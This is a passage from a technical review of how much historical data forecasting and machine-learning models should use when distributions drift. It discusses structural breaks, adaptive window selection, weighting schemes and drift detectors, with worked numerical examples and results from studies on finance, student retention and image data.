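They conclude that the best share of old data is higher when the break is small, when the noise increased at the break, or when few observations have arrived since. The table above illustrates the effect of new observations. With a break of 0.5 and 10 new observations, the best number of old observations to add is 2 or 3 if the noise is the same in both regimes, but 4 if the old noise had half the standard deviation. Their formula implies an exception to the noise condition. When the break is so small that v₂Δ²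 is less than the new noise variance, quieter old data still reduce the error, but the best share is slightly lower because fewer old observations are needed.

When the noise and the spread of the inputs are the same before and after the break, the best share is 1/(2v₂R). For a plain mean, R is Δ²/σ², which gives the formula derived above. With several inputs, R depends on how much the break changes the forecast for the current inputs. In the electricity example, insulation changed only the response to cold. On a warm day when nobody needs heating, the old records would not bias the forecast, and all of them could help to estimate the other coefficients. The best amount of history can therefore differ between forecasts made by the same model from the same record.

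These results assume strict exogeneity, which means that the inputs are independent of the noise in every period, past and future. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice. It fails, for example, whenever a model predicts tomorrow's river flow from today's, because the input, today's flow, includes today's noise.

Old data can even reduce bias. When the sample is short, models that predict a series from its own past tend to underestimate its persistence, meaning how strongly each value resembles the previous one. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, found that data from before a break can offset this error if the break was small, or if it was large but in the right direction. For instance, if the series used to be more persistent, the old records push the estimate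 up. A longer window can then reduce both bias and variance, up to a point.

Analysts also find it hard to gain from old data when they have to estimate the break. In their later paper, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations in which persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through. Using only the data after the estimated break cut the squared forecast error to 63% of what the full record gave, while a rule that used the formula to decide how many old observations to add cut it to 64%. The rule typically did slightly worse than discarding the old data when the coefficients changed, because it relied on error-prone estimates of the break's date and size. It did better mainly when only the noise had changed. In one such case, the noise rose fourfold with 25 observations left, and an analyst who knew the date and dropped everything before it had a 17% larger error than one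 who kept the full record.

Even when old data mislead a model, that alone is not enough reason to discard them. *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (2026) tested five forecasting models on constructed series in which older observations followed the opposite relationship to recent ones. The conflicting history made the forecasts less useful in every comparison. But on real market data, all five models were less accurate when given 64 past daily returns instead of 256. They did not improve on a forecast of zero at either length. The experiment varied how much history the models received as input rather than how much they were trained on, but the trade-off is similar.

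### Longer windows for predicting which students return

*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much history helps when analysts have millions of records and might expect the trade-off to disappear. It uses simulated data first, then student records. The research team is different from the one behind Wild-Time.

Each simulation covered 50 periods with 5,000 cases each. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of 19 inputs into a probability, and tested it on the latest period as they extended the training window further back. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. As the window grew, the AUC improved a little and then levelled off when nothing changed over time, and stayed flat when only the inputs shifted. When the relation between inputs and outcome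 changed gradually, the AUC held steady at first and then fell. It also fell, but by less, when both the inputs and this relation changed.

Two features of the design help explain these results. First, one period already supplied 5,000 cases for 19 inputs, so estimation variance was low and older data could add little. Second, the simulated outcomes came from a logistic model, so the fitted model had exactly the right form, unlike the straight lines fitted earlier to the curve y = x². The flat score is therefore no evidence that shifting inputs are safe for a misspecified model.

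The real data covered 1,307,789 students who first entered one of 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The task was to predict whether a student would enrol again at the same college the following autumn. For each college, the researchers tested on the students who entered in 2021. They trained first on the 2020 entrants, then added earlier years one at a time.

The colleges followed three patterns. At some, a longer window made little difference. At others, accuracy rose steadily but modestly as older years were added to the training data. At the rest, accuracy rose at first and then fell, as expected from the trade-off when the relation drifts. Some colleges benefited from more than one year of data even though the average college had about 4,700 new students a year, already a large sample by the standards of economic forecasting.

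The evidence that concept shift caused the declines is weaker than the simulations suggest. To measure concept shift, Yao and colleagues used the outcomes of similar students to estimate each student's chance of returning. They then compared these estimates between the training and test years and removed the part of the difference that shifts in the inputs could explain. Across all colleges and windows, this measure had no significant relation to accuracy. Among the third of training sets with the most students, the relation was negative and significant. The researchers suggest that noise hides the effect in smaller sets, which is plausible, but they looked for this pattern after the overall test had found no significant relation. The windows also overlap heavily and share one test year, which fell during the Covid-19 pandemic.

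The researchers also report a positive interaction between the two kinds of shift in the larger training sets, and conclude that each makes the other more harmful. But in a regression that predicts accuracy, a positive interaction means that concept shift lowers accuracy less where covariate shift is also large. That would fit the simulation, in which accuracy fell less when both kinds were present.

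### Who loses when the window grows

A training window that is best on average can be wrong for part of the population. In another of the simulations, the relation between inputs and outcome changed for only one of two groups. As the window grew, a single model fitted to both groups moved closer to the stable group's relation, so its accuracy improved for that group and fell for the other. When only one group's inputs shifted, the difference in accuracy between the groups stayed about the same as the window grew.

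Yao and colleagues also divided the simulated population into four groups, using two attributes at once. The differences in accuracy could shrink when the relation changed in the same direction for both attributes and grow when it changed in opposite directions. So an analyst who checked each attribute separately could miss a group for which the model did especially badly.

In the student data, the researchers compared four groups defined by gender and by whether a student belonged to an underrepresented minority. Predictions were not consistently less accurate for any one group across the colleges. But the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups was larger where the groups differed more in measured concept shift, and this relation was significant. Differences in covariate shift had no such relation to the gap. A college that adds ten years of records to steady its predictions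 should check accuracy for each group, because the added records may describe some of its current students much better than others.

### When old regimes return

Older data can be more useful than newer data when past conditions return. The rules so far allow for this only where the errors of several regimes happen to cancel. Suppose 10 observations have arrived since a regime returned, and the record also holds 40 from the last time it applied. If the mean is the same both times, the old observations add no bias, and including them reduces the error from σ²/10 to σ²/50. A window long enough to include them would also include everything in between. The usefulness of old data depends on their difference Δ from the present, and a return makes Δ small again however many years have passed. Pesaran and Timmermann similarly point out that, in series with several breaks, early data lose value if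 the coefficients keep trending in one direction but can be more useful than recent data if the coefficients revert.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculated how much reusing past data reduces error. They consider a series of T observations that switches S times among M levels. After n observations of a level, their average is typically off by about σ/√n. These errors add up to about 2σ√(T/S) over a stretch of T/S observations, so an analyst who starts afresh after every switch accumulates a total error of about 2σ√(ST). An analyst who recognises each level and pools all its past observations has only M averages to learn, and accumulates about 2σ√(MT). With 100 switches among 4 levels, pooling cuts the total error by a factor of five.

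The analyst first needs new observations to recognise which level has returned, and needs more of them when the levels are close together or the data are noisy. Gafni and colleagues prove that pooling cannot achieve its full benefit if the number of switches is much larger than the square root of T, because too much of the record then goes into detecting them. Mistakes also accumulate, because when the analyst misses a short stretch at another level, its observations enter the stored record and bias every forecast that reuses them. In Gafni and colleagues' simulations with contaminated records, the error first fell and then rose as they allowed more reuse. Their method limits how much any stored block can influence later forecasts. It beat three alternatives, including one that discounted data by age, on a year of gas-sensor readings. But the researchers had arranged the readings so that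 the same three gas concentrations kept returning, so the test does not show how often real conditions repeat closely enough for old data to be useful.

Financial markets provide a more natural test, because calm and turbulent periods alternate on their own. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, forecast the next day's price range for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks. They gave each forecast an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, with a width based on 250 past forecast errors. When these were the most recent 250, the intervals contained the true value on 90% of days between 2012 and 2025. On the 156 days that followed a high reading of the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, they contained it only 76% of the time for the funds and 78% for the stocks. After a long calm spell, the 250 most recent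 errors included few or none from turbulent days, so the intervals were too narrow.

Han and Lin then used half of the memory for recent errors and divided the other half into stores for calm, moderate and turbulent days. From these stores, each forecast used only the errors that matched current conditions. Coverage on high-volatility days rose to 85% for the funds and 86% for the stocks, compared with only 77% and 79% when old errors were drawn without regard to volatility. In a separate comparison, choosing the oldest errors also gave much worse results than matching errors by volatility. The benefit therefore came from matching conditions, not from using older errors. It was largest in the first five days of a new turbulent period, before recent memory had refilled with relevant errors.

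All these comparisons used the same forecasting model, which learned only from about the last three years of data. The experiment therefore shows that old data is useful for judging uncertainty, but not that it improves the forecasts. It also covers only 13 turbulent episodes. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, the matched errors did better in 10 of them for the funds and in 9 for the stocks.

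## Can the data show how far back to look?

The formulas for the best window require the speed of the drift, or the date and size of the last break, and analysts rarely know any of these. They also cannot easily measure how far the past differs from the present, because they may have only one observation from the present.

Inoue and colleagues choose how far back to look by estimating the model's current coefficients. They first test whether the coefficients have changed, and use the full record if the test finds no change. Otherwise they fit coefficients that change linearly over a fairly long pilot window, and take the values at the end of that window as the current ones. They then choose the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the one those values give. In forecasts for the United States, the method helped more with output growth than with inflation, where the coefficients were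 less likely to vary. The analyst still has to choose the pilot window.

### Doubling the window until the averages differ

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) shows how to choose a window without estimating the drift. The algorithm starts with the newest observation and repeatedly tests whether it can double the window. If the last 2r observations differ from the last r by no more than noise would allow, it doubles the window, because the older data reduce variance and show no sign of a large bias. If they differ by more, some of the older data must come from a different distribution, and the algorithm stops at r.

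Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the current mean of a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The mean has been 10 for the last 40 observations and was 8 before that, but the analyst doesn't know this. The tolerance here is 2/√r.

| Window r | Average of last r | Average of last 2r | Difference | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
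| 4 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 9.3 | **0.7** | **0.35** |

The algorithm stops at 32 observations. The typical error of their average is 0.18, compared with 0.16 for an analyst who knew about the change and used all 40.

The procedure can miss a smaller change. If the mean had risen by only 0.5, the difference at r = 32 would be about 0.19, which is within the tolerance, and every later doubling would probably pass too. With 1,024 observations, the final estimate would be about 0.48 too low, three times the typical error of an estimate from the last 40.

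The algorithm's guarantee allows for such cases because it holds only up to a constant factor. To state it for models as well as averages, Mazzetto and Upfal measure how far two distributions differ by their discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all the rules in the analyst's family, between a rule's expected loss under one distribution and under the other. Let D(r) be the largest discrepancy between the present distribution and any of the last r. With high probability, the loss of the rule fitted to the chosen window exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most

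C × min over r of [c/√r + D(r)].

Here C is a constant, and c depends on how flexible the family is and how much confidence the analyst wants, and includes a term that grows extremely slowly with r. The bound means that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best compromise between noise and drift, without any information about the drift.

If the distribution has not changed, D(r) is zero and the bound shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T for a record of T observations. If the distribution moves by at most δ per step, a window of order δ^(−2/3) achieves a bound of order δ^(1/3). The best window for a steadily drifting mean also scales as δ^(−2/3).

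The algorithm can also do better than a method based on a known δ and the assumption that changes add up. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case in which the correct labels flip back and forth in two small regions, so the distribution changes by δ at every step but never gets further than δ from the present one. For δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, an analyst who assumed that changes add up would keep about 100 observations and could guarantee only that the error is at most about 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole record, and its error approaches 0.001 as the record grows. For classification, Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

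However, the constants in the published stopping rule matter in practice. In the simplest application, estimating a single proportion with 95% confidence, standard bounds give a tolerance above 0.5 for every window up to 1,024 observations. But the proportion in the last r observations can never differ from that in the last 2r by more than 0.5, so the algorithm could not stop before 2,048 observations, even if the proportion had jumped from 0% to 100% the day before. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that adaptation is possible but report no experiments. An analyst with fifty annual records would need a much smaller tolerance and would lose the formal guarantee.

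The discrepancy can also be hard to calculate. For classifiers, the algorithm flips the labels in the newer half of the window and looks for the single rule that best fits both halves. One rule can fit both if the relation has reversed, but no rule does better than guessing if the relation has not changed, because the flipped labels contradict the older ones. Finding the best rule exactly is too slow for many families of rules, and an approximate answer weakens the guarantee. The discrepancy also covers every rule in the family, so a change that affects only rules no analyst would choose may stop the window from growing.

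### Comparing two models, then many

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, avoid that last problem by working with the losses of particular models. They first ask how large a given model's expected loss is now. The data arrive in periods, such as months, and the analyst averages the model's losses over the last k periods. For each k, the method calculates two quantities:

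- a noise allowance ψ̂(k), based on how much the losses vary within the window
- a bias estimate φ̂(k), which is the largest difference between the average over k periods and the average over any shorter window, after subtracting the noise allowances of both windows (or zero if nothing remains).

It then chooses the k with the smallest sum φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k). In the invented series above, with a noise allowance of 1/√k and the same window lengths, the sum falls from 1.00 for one observation to 0.18 for 32, then rises to 0.52 for 64, so the method also chooses 32.

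The guarantee has a similar form to Mazzetto and Upfal's. With high probability, and up to a logarithmic factor,

error in the estimated loss ≤ min over k of [φ(k) + ψ(k)],

where φ(k) is the largest difference between the model's expected loss now and in any period of the window, and ψ(k) is the true noise level. If the last change happened K periods ago, the estimate is about as accurate as one from an analyst who knew K and used only those periods. The noise allowance depends on the observed variance, so it is tighter when the losses vary little. Mazzetto and Upfal use a bound that has to hold for any distribution.

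To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the same method to the difference between the models' losses on each record. Suppose a crisis raises one model's average loss from 5 to 9 and the other's from 4 to 8. Pre-crisis data would give a misleading estimate of either model's current loss, but the difference stays at 1, so the old data still help to show which model is better. The best window for choosing between models can therefore be longer than the best window for estimating one model's loss.

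When there are many models, the method runs a knockout tournament, pairing them up and keeping the better of each pair until one is left. With m models, this takes m − 1 comparisons. Han and colleagues prove that the winner is nearly as good as the best candidate, up to logarithmic factors and the same kind of compromise between noise and drift. The proof covers squared error and assumes no covariate shift.

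The tournament was tested on two real datasets. The first task was to estimate the share of deep-learning papers in arXiv's machine-learning category in each of 200 weeks, using a small sample of papers per week. The second was to predict apartment prices in Dubai in each of 192 months, using 211,432 sales from 2008 to 2023. For the apartments, the ten candidates paired each of two learning algorithms with each of five training windows. The comparison methods chose among the same candidates based on average loss over a fixed number of recent periods.

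| Periods used to choose the model | Paper topics, excess squared error (× 1,000) | Apartment prices, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | **0.069** |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | **1.7** | 0.091 |
| 256 (in effect, all) | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive method was not the best on either record, but it avoided the large errors of a badly chosen window. A four-month window was best for apartment prices, but a four-week window did poorly on paper topics, where the share drifted slowly. A fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive method on both records, although an analyst would have had no reason to pick 16 in advance. The experiments used a smaller noise allowance than the proofs require, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the version tested.

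### Adaptive windows for financial risk

Both guarantees assume independent observations, but turbulent days in financial markets tend to cluster. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) develops a method that accounts for this and applies it to forecasting two measures that banks use. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss on those days.

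The method fits a forecast to each candidate window and scores it on every shorter window of the most recent days. It compares each score with that of a forecast fitted to the shorter window alone, which can never do worse on those days. If the longer window's forecast is worse by more than a threshold on any shorter window, the method rejects the longer window. It then uses the longest window that remains.

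The threshold comes from the bootstrap, a way of measuring noise by resampling. The method randomly draws short blocks of consecutive days from the last i days, with repeats, so that clusters of turbulent days stay together. It refits the forecast to this sample and records how much worse than the original the refitted forecast scores on the actual days. The threshold is the 90th percentile of 1,000 such results. For example, suppose that 250 days ago the mean of a series rose by 1, and that the noise is independent from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of the last 500 days is then off by about 0.5, which adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the recent days. The threshold would be about 0.003, so the method would reject the longer window.

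The 90% level applies to each comparison separately. A long window has to pass many comparisons, so the method will reject it more than 10% of the time even if nothing has changed.

Li and colleagues tested the method on daily losses of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They compared it with fixed windows and with an earlier adaptive method by Huang and Wang, whose threshold follows a preset formula. The table gives the average score (in percent, lower is better) for forecasting both risk measures together.

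| Period | Bootstrap threshold | Preset threshold | Last 250 days | Last 750 days | All past days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | **2.26** | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | **3.19** | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Covid-19 | 4.05 | **3.88** | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | **2.30** | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, the bootstrap method's score was about 4% lower than the best fixed window's and 7% lower than the full record's. The preset threshold did better than the bootstrap method in the 2008 crisis and during the pandemic, and a fixed window of 750 days did slightly better during the tariff episode. These results cover one index, and three crises are too few to show which threshold is better in a crisis.

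The simulations show more clearly when adapting the window helps. When the mean jumped once, the bootstrap method's excess loss in forecasting Value-at-Risk was 36% lower than a 250-observation window's. But in two simulations where the mean wandered at random, the fixed window's excess loss was 9% and 16% lower than the bootstrap method's. If the drift is steady, one well-chosen window works for the whole record, and selecting a new one each day adds noise.

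### Weighting the past instead of cutting it off

An analyst can also avoid choosing a single cut-off. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, fit the same model to many windows and average the forecasts. When the model is a plain mean, this gives recent observations more weight, because they appear in every window. With windows of 10, 20 and 40 observations, each of the newest ten gets seven times the weight of each of the oldest twenty.

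They calculated the effect for a record of 100 observations with a noise variance of 1, averaging over every window length from 5 to 100 observations. If the mean never changed, averaging raised the expected squared forecast error by only 0.008 compared with using the full record. If the mean had jumped by one standard deviation of the noise ten observations earlier, averaging reduced the error from 1.82 to 1.51. Knowing the date of the jump would have reduced it to 1.10. When the date had to come from a statistical test, averaging did better than the test for jumps of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, but worse for a jump of one standard deviation.

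On real data the benefit was less clear. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows gave a root mean squared error about 3% lower than using only the data after the last estimated break, and the improvement was statistically significant for 40% to 45% of the indices. But using all past data also reduced the error by 3%, and averaging was not significantly better than that for any index. The experiment is therefore evidence against estimating break dates in very noisy data, but it gives little evidence that averaging over windows is better than using all past data.

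Exponential weights, which shrink by a constant factor γ with each period of age, also avoid a sharp cut-off, but the analyst has to choose γ instead of a window length. For a long record, the weighted mean has the same variance as an equal-weight average of 39 observations when γ = 0.95, and of 199 when γ = 0.99. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, 0.95 did better than averaging over windows after large breaks and worse after small ones, while the reverse was true for 0.99. On the index futures, both values of γ gave errors within half a percent of those from averaging over windows.

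Jeong and colleagues derive the weights from a model of how distributions change. In their method, RIDER, every period's distribution is a random distortion of one common parent distribution. For each small region of possible records, a factor W_t gives how much more or less common such records are in period t than in the parent. The best weights β₁, …, β_K on the last K periods are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise

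E[(W_{T+1} − Σ β_k W_{T+1−k})²] + Σ β_k² r_k,

where r_k is larger when the kth most recent period has fewer records. The first term measures how poorly the weighted past matches the next period, and the second measures sampling noise.

Several familiar methods are special cases. If noise dominates, the best weights are equal for all records. If there is almost no noise, each distortion depends only on the one before, and successive periods are strongly related, the newest period gets most of the weight and the others share the rest equally. With ten periods and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring ones, the newest period gets 0.64 and the others get 0.04 each. A slightly richer model of the distortions gives exponential weights plus an equal share for every period. The analyst can therefore mix these three patterns and choose the proportions by cross-validation, comparing the errors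 of different mixtures on held-out data.

The even share persists because the distributions in this model always tend to return to the same parent. A structural break violates that assumption. Jeong and colleagues intend the method for changes that remain after the analyst has dealt with trends, seasons and known breaks.

One test of RIDER used the yearbook portraits and refitted the last layer of networks that other methods had trained. Accuracy on portraits from after 1970 improved for ten of eleven training methods, and for standard training it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. The comparison networks were not refitted, so part of the gain may come from the refitting rather than from RIDER's weights. A second test used RIDER on its own to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012. It had significantly lower errors than pooling the data or using the last ten weeks,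 but did no better than ordinary exponential weights (p = 0.57). Its fitted weights were close to exponential on average, which explains the similar results and suggests that the simpler method was enough.

All these schemes give every record from the same date the same weight. But some old records remain useful for longer than others. A photograph of a mountain from 2005 may still help a classifier recognise mountains, whereas one of a telephone may not help it recognise telephones. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, describe a method developed at Google that learns such differences. It trains a second network alongside the main model to weight each record by its content and age, with the aim of improving the main model's accuracy on later data. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) gives the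 formula for a record x from time t as

weight(x, t) = Σ g_j(x) e^(−a_j(T−t)).

The decay rates a_j are the same for all records, and the second network outputs g_j(x), which determines how much each rate counts for a particular record.

The largest test used 39 million photographs from a ten-year period, with the first five years for training and the next five for testing. The learned weights improved accuracy by up to 15% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to 46%. But they reduced accuracy on the distant past, so the method is suited to predicting the future and not to working equally well across all eras.

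Jain and Shenoy also compared two ways of training without such weights. A model trained on all the photographs in random order was much more accurate at the end of the training period than one trained month by month. But the month-by-month model lost accuracy more slowly over the following years, because it depended less on old data.

### Does finding drift depend on how the data were cut?

Many systems use a drift detector to decide when to discard old data. As Khan and Sadaoui explain, one common type compares a model's performance in two windows and signals drift if the difference exceeds a threshold. Short windows catch sudden changes better but can miss gradual ones, and long windows can miss rapid ones.

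*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that this makes the result depend on how the analyst cuts the data. In an example adapted from the paper, the mean of a series rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. Cutting the series in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which is close to the mean at the start or the end. Cutting it at step 90 gives 4.5 and 9.5, so the later average is close to the final mean, but the earlier one is even further from the starting mean. To choose the right cut, the analyst would need to know how the series had changed, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

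Their other objection is that nobody can check the detector's answers, because real data rarely come with a record of when the distribution changed. Researchers often cite improved accuracy instead. But a detector that often raises false alarms can also improve accuracy, because each alarm triggers retraining on new data.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. They compared models that used drift detectors against random forests, which combine many decision trees. They retrained the forests at regular intervals, one on all past data and the other on only the latest batch. When they updated the two strongest streaming methods on the same schedule, the most accurate model on each stream was one of the two forests. The forest trained on all past data beat the other on 8 of the 11 streams.

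This is good evidence that a detector is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence for keeping all the data. On most streams, the latest batch contained only 50 records, so the comparison was between a very short window and the longest possible one. An intermediate window might have beaten both.

Gower-Winter and colleagues say that the dilemma applies to any choice of training window. It is less serious for methods designed to keep error low, because these do not need to identify changes correctly. An analyst can check the methods' forecasts against the outcomes without knowing when the distribution changed, and a missed change matters only if it makes the forecasts worse. In the invented series, the doubling algorithm could not choose the ideal window of 40 observations because it tried only powers of two, but this raised its typical error by just 0.02.

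Recent changes remain a problem however far back the analyst looks. If the mean jumped one observation ago, that observation could just as well be noise, and the guaranteed accuracy is no better than a single observation can provide. The guarantees also apply only to the present distribution, so they do not cover changes between now and the forecast period.

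## Does a more complex model need a longer history?

An analyst who shortens the training window to avoid outdated data may also need a simpler model, since flexible models need more data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues treat the two choices as one problem in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (revised August 2026). They derive a bound on prediction error, then use American stock returns to test a method that chooses the model and the window together.

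### A bound with three parts

The bound limits a fitted rule's excess error, which is its expected squared error in the present period minus that of the best possible rule. Suppose the analyst fits a rule from a family F to the n records of the last k periods. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the excess error is at most

M(F) + [r(F, n) + 1/n] + V(k).

M(F) is misspecification, the excess error of the best rule in the family.

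The bracketed expression is the estimation variance. In it, r(F, n) measures how closely the better rules in the family can match pure noise on n training records. For linear rules with d inputs, r(F, n) is at most proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of inputs requires twice as many records to keep this bound the same.

The drift bias, V(k), is the largest total variation distance between the present distribution and that of any period in the window. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it rained on 10% of days in an old period and rains on 25% now, the distance is at least 0.15.

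| Choice | Misspecification | Estimation variance | Drift bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex family | falls | rises | no direct effect |
| Longer window | no effect | falls | rises or stays the same |

Complexity therefore affects the best window through estimation variance. Suppose there is one record per period and the distribution moves steadily, so that V(k) = ηk. For a linear model with d inputs, the sum d/k + ηk is smallest at a window of k = √(d/η) periods, so a model with four times as many inputs needs a window twice as long.

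An analyst cannot use the bound to calculate the window's length in years, because its constants are unspecified. The bound also assumes independent records and bounded returns. V(k) depends on the most unusual period in the window, so one unusual month affects it as much as a whole window of equally unusual months.

Total variation also counts harmless changes, such as a rise in noise that leaves the best prediction unchanged. Capponi and colleagues prove a finer version that replaces V(k) with two terms. One is the squared difference between the old and present relations, averaged over today's inputs, and the other measures covariate shift.

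### Why some drift bias is unavoidable

Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can eliminate the error caused by drift in the worst case. Suppose 10% of cases are of a rare type whose outcome has always been 0. In the present period their outcome is either 1 or −1, and an analyst cannot tell which from past data. Predicting 0 for these cases gives an expected squared error of 0.1. Predicting 1 gives an error of 0 if the outcome is 1 and 0.4 if it is −1. Every prediction has an error of at least 0.1 in one of the two situations, and 0.1 is also the total variation distance between past and present.

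In general, if past distributions may differ from the present one by up to V, every method has a worst-case excess error of at least a constant times M(F) + 1/n + V. Real drift can do less harm than the worst case, since an analyst can extrapolate a steady trend. The lower bound has only 1/n where the upper bound has r(F, n), which is much larger for a flexible family. It therefore proves that drift adds unavoidable error in the worst case, but leaves open whether complex families must have as much estimation variance as the upper bound allows.

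### A sloping line with a small wave

In an example from the same paper, the true relation is

y = c_t·x + γ sin(2πx) + noise,

where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. The slope c_t changes by η each period, and the analyst gets one observation per period. A linear model can follow the slope but not the wave, so its misspecification is about γ². A kernel model, which can follow any smooth curve, has no misspecification here. But its estimation variance falls more slowly as the window grows, as k^(−2/3) instead of 1/k. With 1,000 observations and all constants set to 1, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001.

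For both models, drift bias is about ηk. The linear model's best window is then about η^(−1/2), with an error of order γ² + η^(1/2). The kernel model's best window is about η^(−3/5), with an error of order η^(2/5). The table shows the sum of the three parts of the bound at these windows for γ = 0.2, again with all constants set to 1.

| Drift per period η | Linear: window | Linear: error | Kernel: window | Kernel: error |
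|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 316 | 0.046 | 1,000 | **0.020** |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.060 | 251 | **0.050** |
| 0.001 | 32 | **0.103** | 63 | 0.126 |
| 0.01 | 10 | **0.240** | 16 | 0.317 |

The kernel model's best window is always longer than the linear model's, but its error is lower only when drift is slow. The two models have equal error when η is of order γ⁵, which is 0.00032 here. With faster drift, the kernel model cannot use enough observations to learn the wave, so a line has the lower error. Choosing the kernel model and giving it too much history is worse still. At η = 0.0001, a window of 5,000 observations would raise its error tenfold, to about 0.5.

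The exact powers depend on how the bound measures drift. Under the finer measure, an old slope that differs by ηk adds only about (ηk)² to the squared error. The best windows then grow to about η^(−2/3) for the line, as in the earlier case of a steadily drifting mean, and η^(−3/4) for the kernel model. The complex model still needs the longer window, but the drift at which the line becomes the better choice rises about fivefold, from γ⁵ to γ⁴, or 0.0016 in this example.

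### Seventeen industries from 1990 to 2016

Capponi and colleagues used daily returns on portfolios of stocks from 17 American industries, with 129 predictors and data starting in September 1987. They first compared three models, refitting each every month. One was a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) fitted to the last 64 months. The other two were random forests, one fitted to the same 64 months and the other to all past data.

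In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the forest trained on 64 months of data beat the forest trained on all the data in at least half of the industries. During the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, the ridge regression beat the forest trained on all the data in more than half of the industries. Capponi and colleagues conclude that outdated data can cancel out the advantage of a more flexible model.

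The recession results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Until early 1993 the record held at most 64 months of data, so in 1990 the ridge regression and both forests had the same training data. The ridge regression's advantage in that recession must therefore come from its simplicity, not from a shorter window. In the two later recessions, the comparison changes both the model and the window, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

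### Choosing the model and the window together

For the main test, Capponi and colleagues combined 28 versions of four model types (random forests, ridge regression and two other penalised linear regressions) with six training windows, from one month to the full record. Their method, ATOMS, chooses among these candidates every month with a knockout tournament like that of Han and colleagues. For each pair of candidates, it decides separately how much past performance to compare. The new proof also allows for covariate shift.

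Some comparison methods chose from the same candidates by average error over the last 32 months, the last 128 months or the whole record. Another used cross-validation on the last 36 months. The final one was a regime-switching model, which fits one linear regression to each of two hidden market states. The scores are out-of-sample R² relative to a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries.

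| Method | 1990–2016 | June–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (ATOMS) | **0.049** | **0.027** | **0.125** | **0.041** |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Whole record | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Regime-switching | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

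Over the full period, the adaptive method's R² was 14% higher than the best fixed window's, which corresponds to a reduction of about 0.6% in squared error. The gain was very small in 2001, when the adaptive method's R² was 0.125 against 0.123 for the 128-month window, and in the financial crisis, when it was 0.041 against 0.039 for the whole record. Capponi and colleagues report no standard errors for these differences.

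The fixed windows in the table set how much past performance the analyst uses to choose a model. They do not set the training window. All but the regime-switching model could vary both the training window and the type of model. The 14% therefore measures the gain from adapting the selection period. It does not measure the gain from choosing the model and the training window together instead of one after the other.

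The clearest gain from the 32-month window came in 1990. Capponi and colleagues attribute it to the oil shock after Iraq invaded Kuwait, which made older data a poor guide. But the whole record then contained only 33 to 37 months, so the window left out only one to five months, all from late 1987 and January 1988. From July 1990 onwards, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. A few days of extreme losses can dominate an average squared error, so the crash may explain much of the difference between −0.031 and 0.009.

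The best fixed window was the shortest in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2008, so using less history is not always better in a crisis. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer record helps steady comparisons when returns are volatile, and that it may include earlier crises that resemble the present one more than the calm months just before it.

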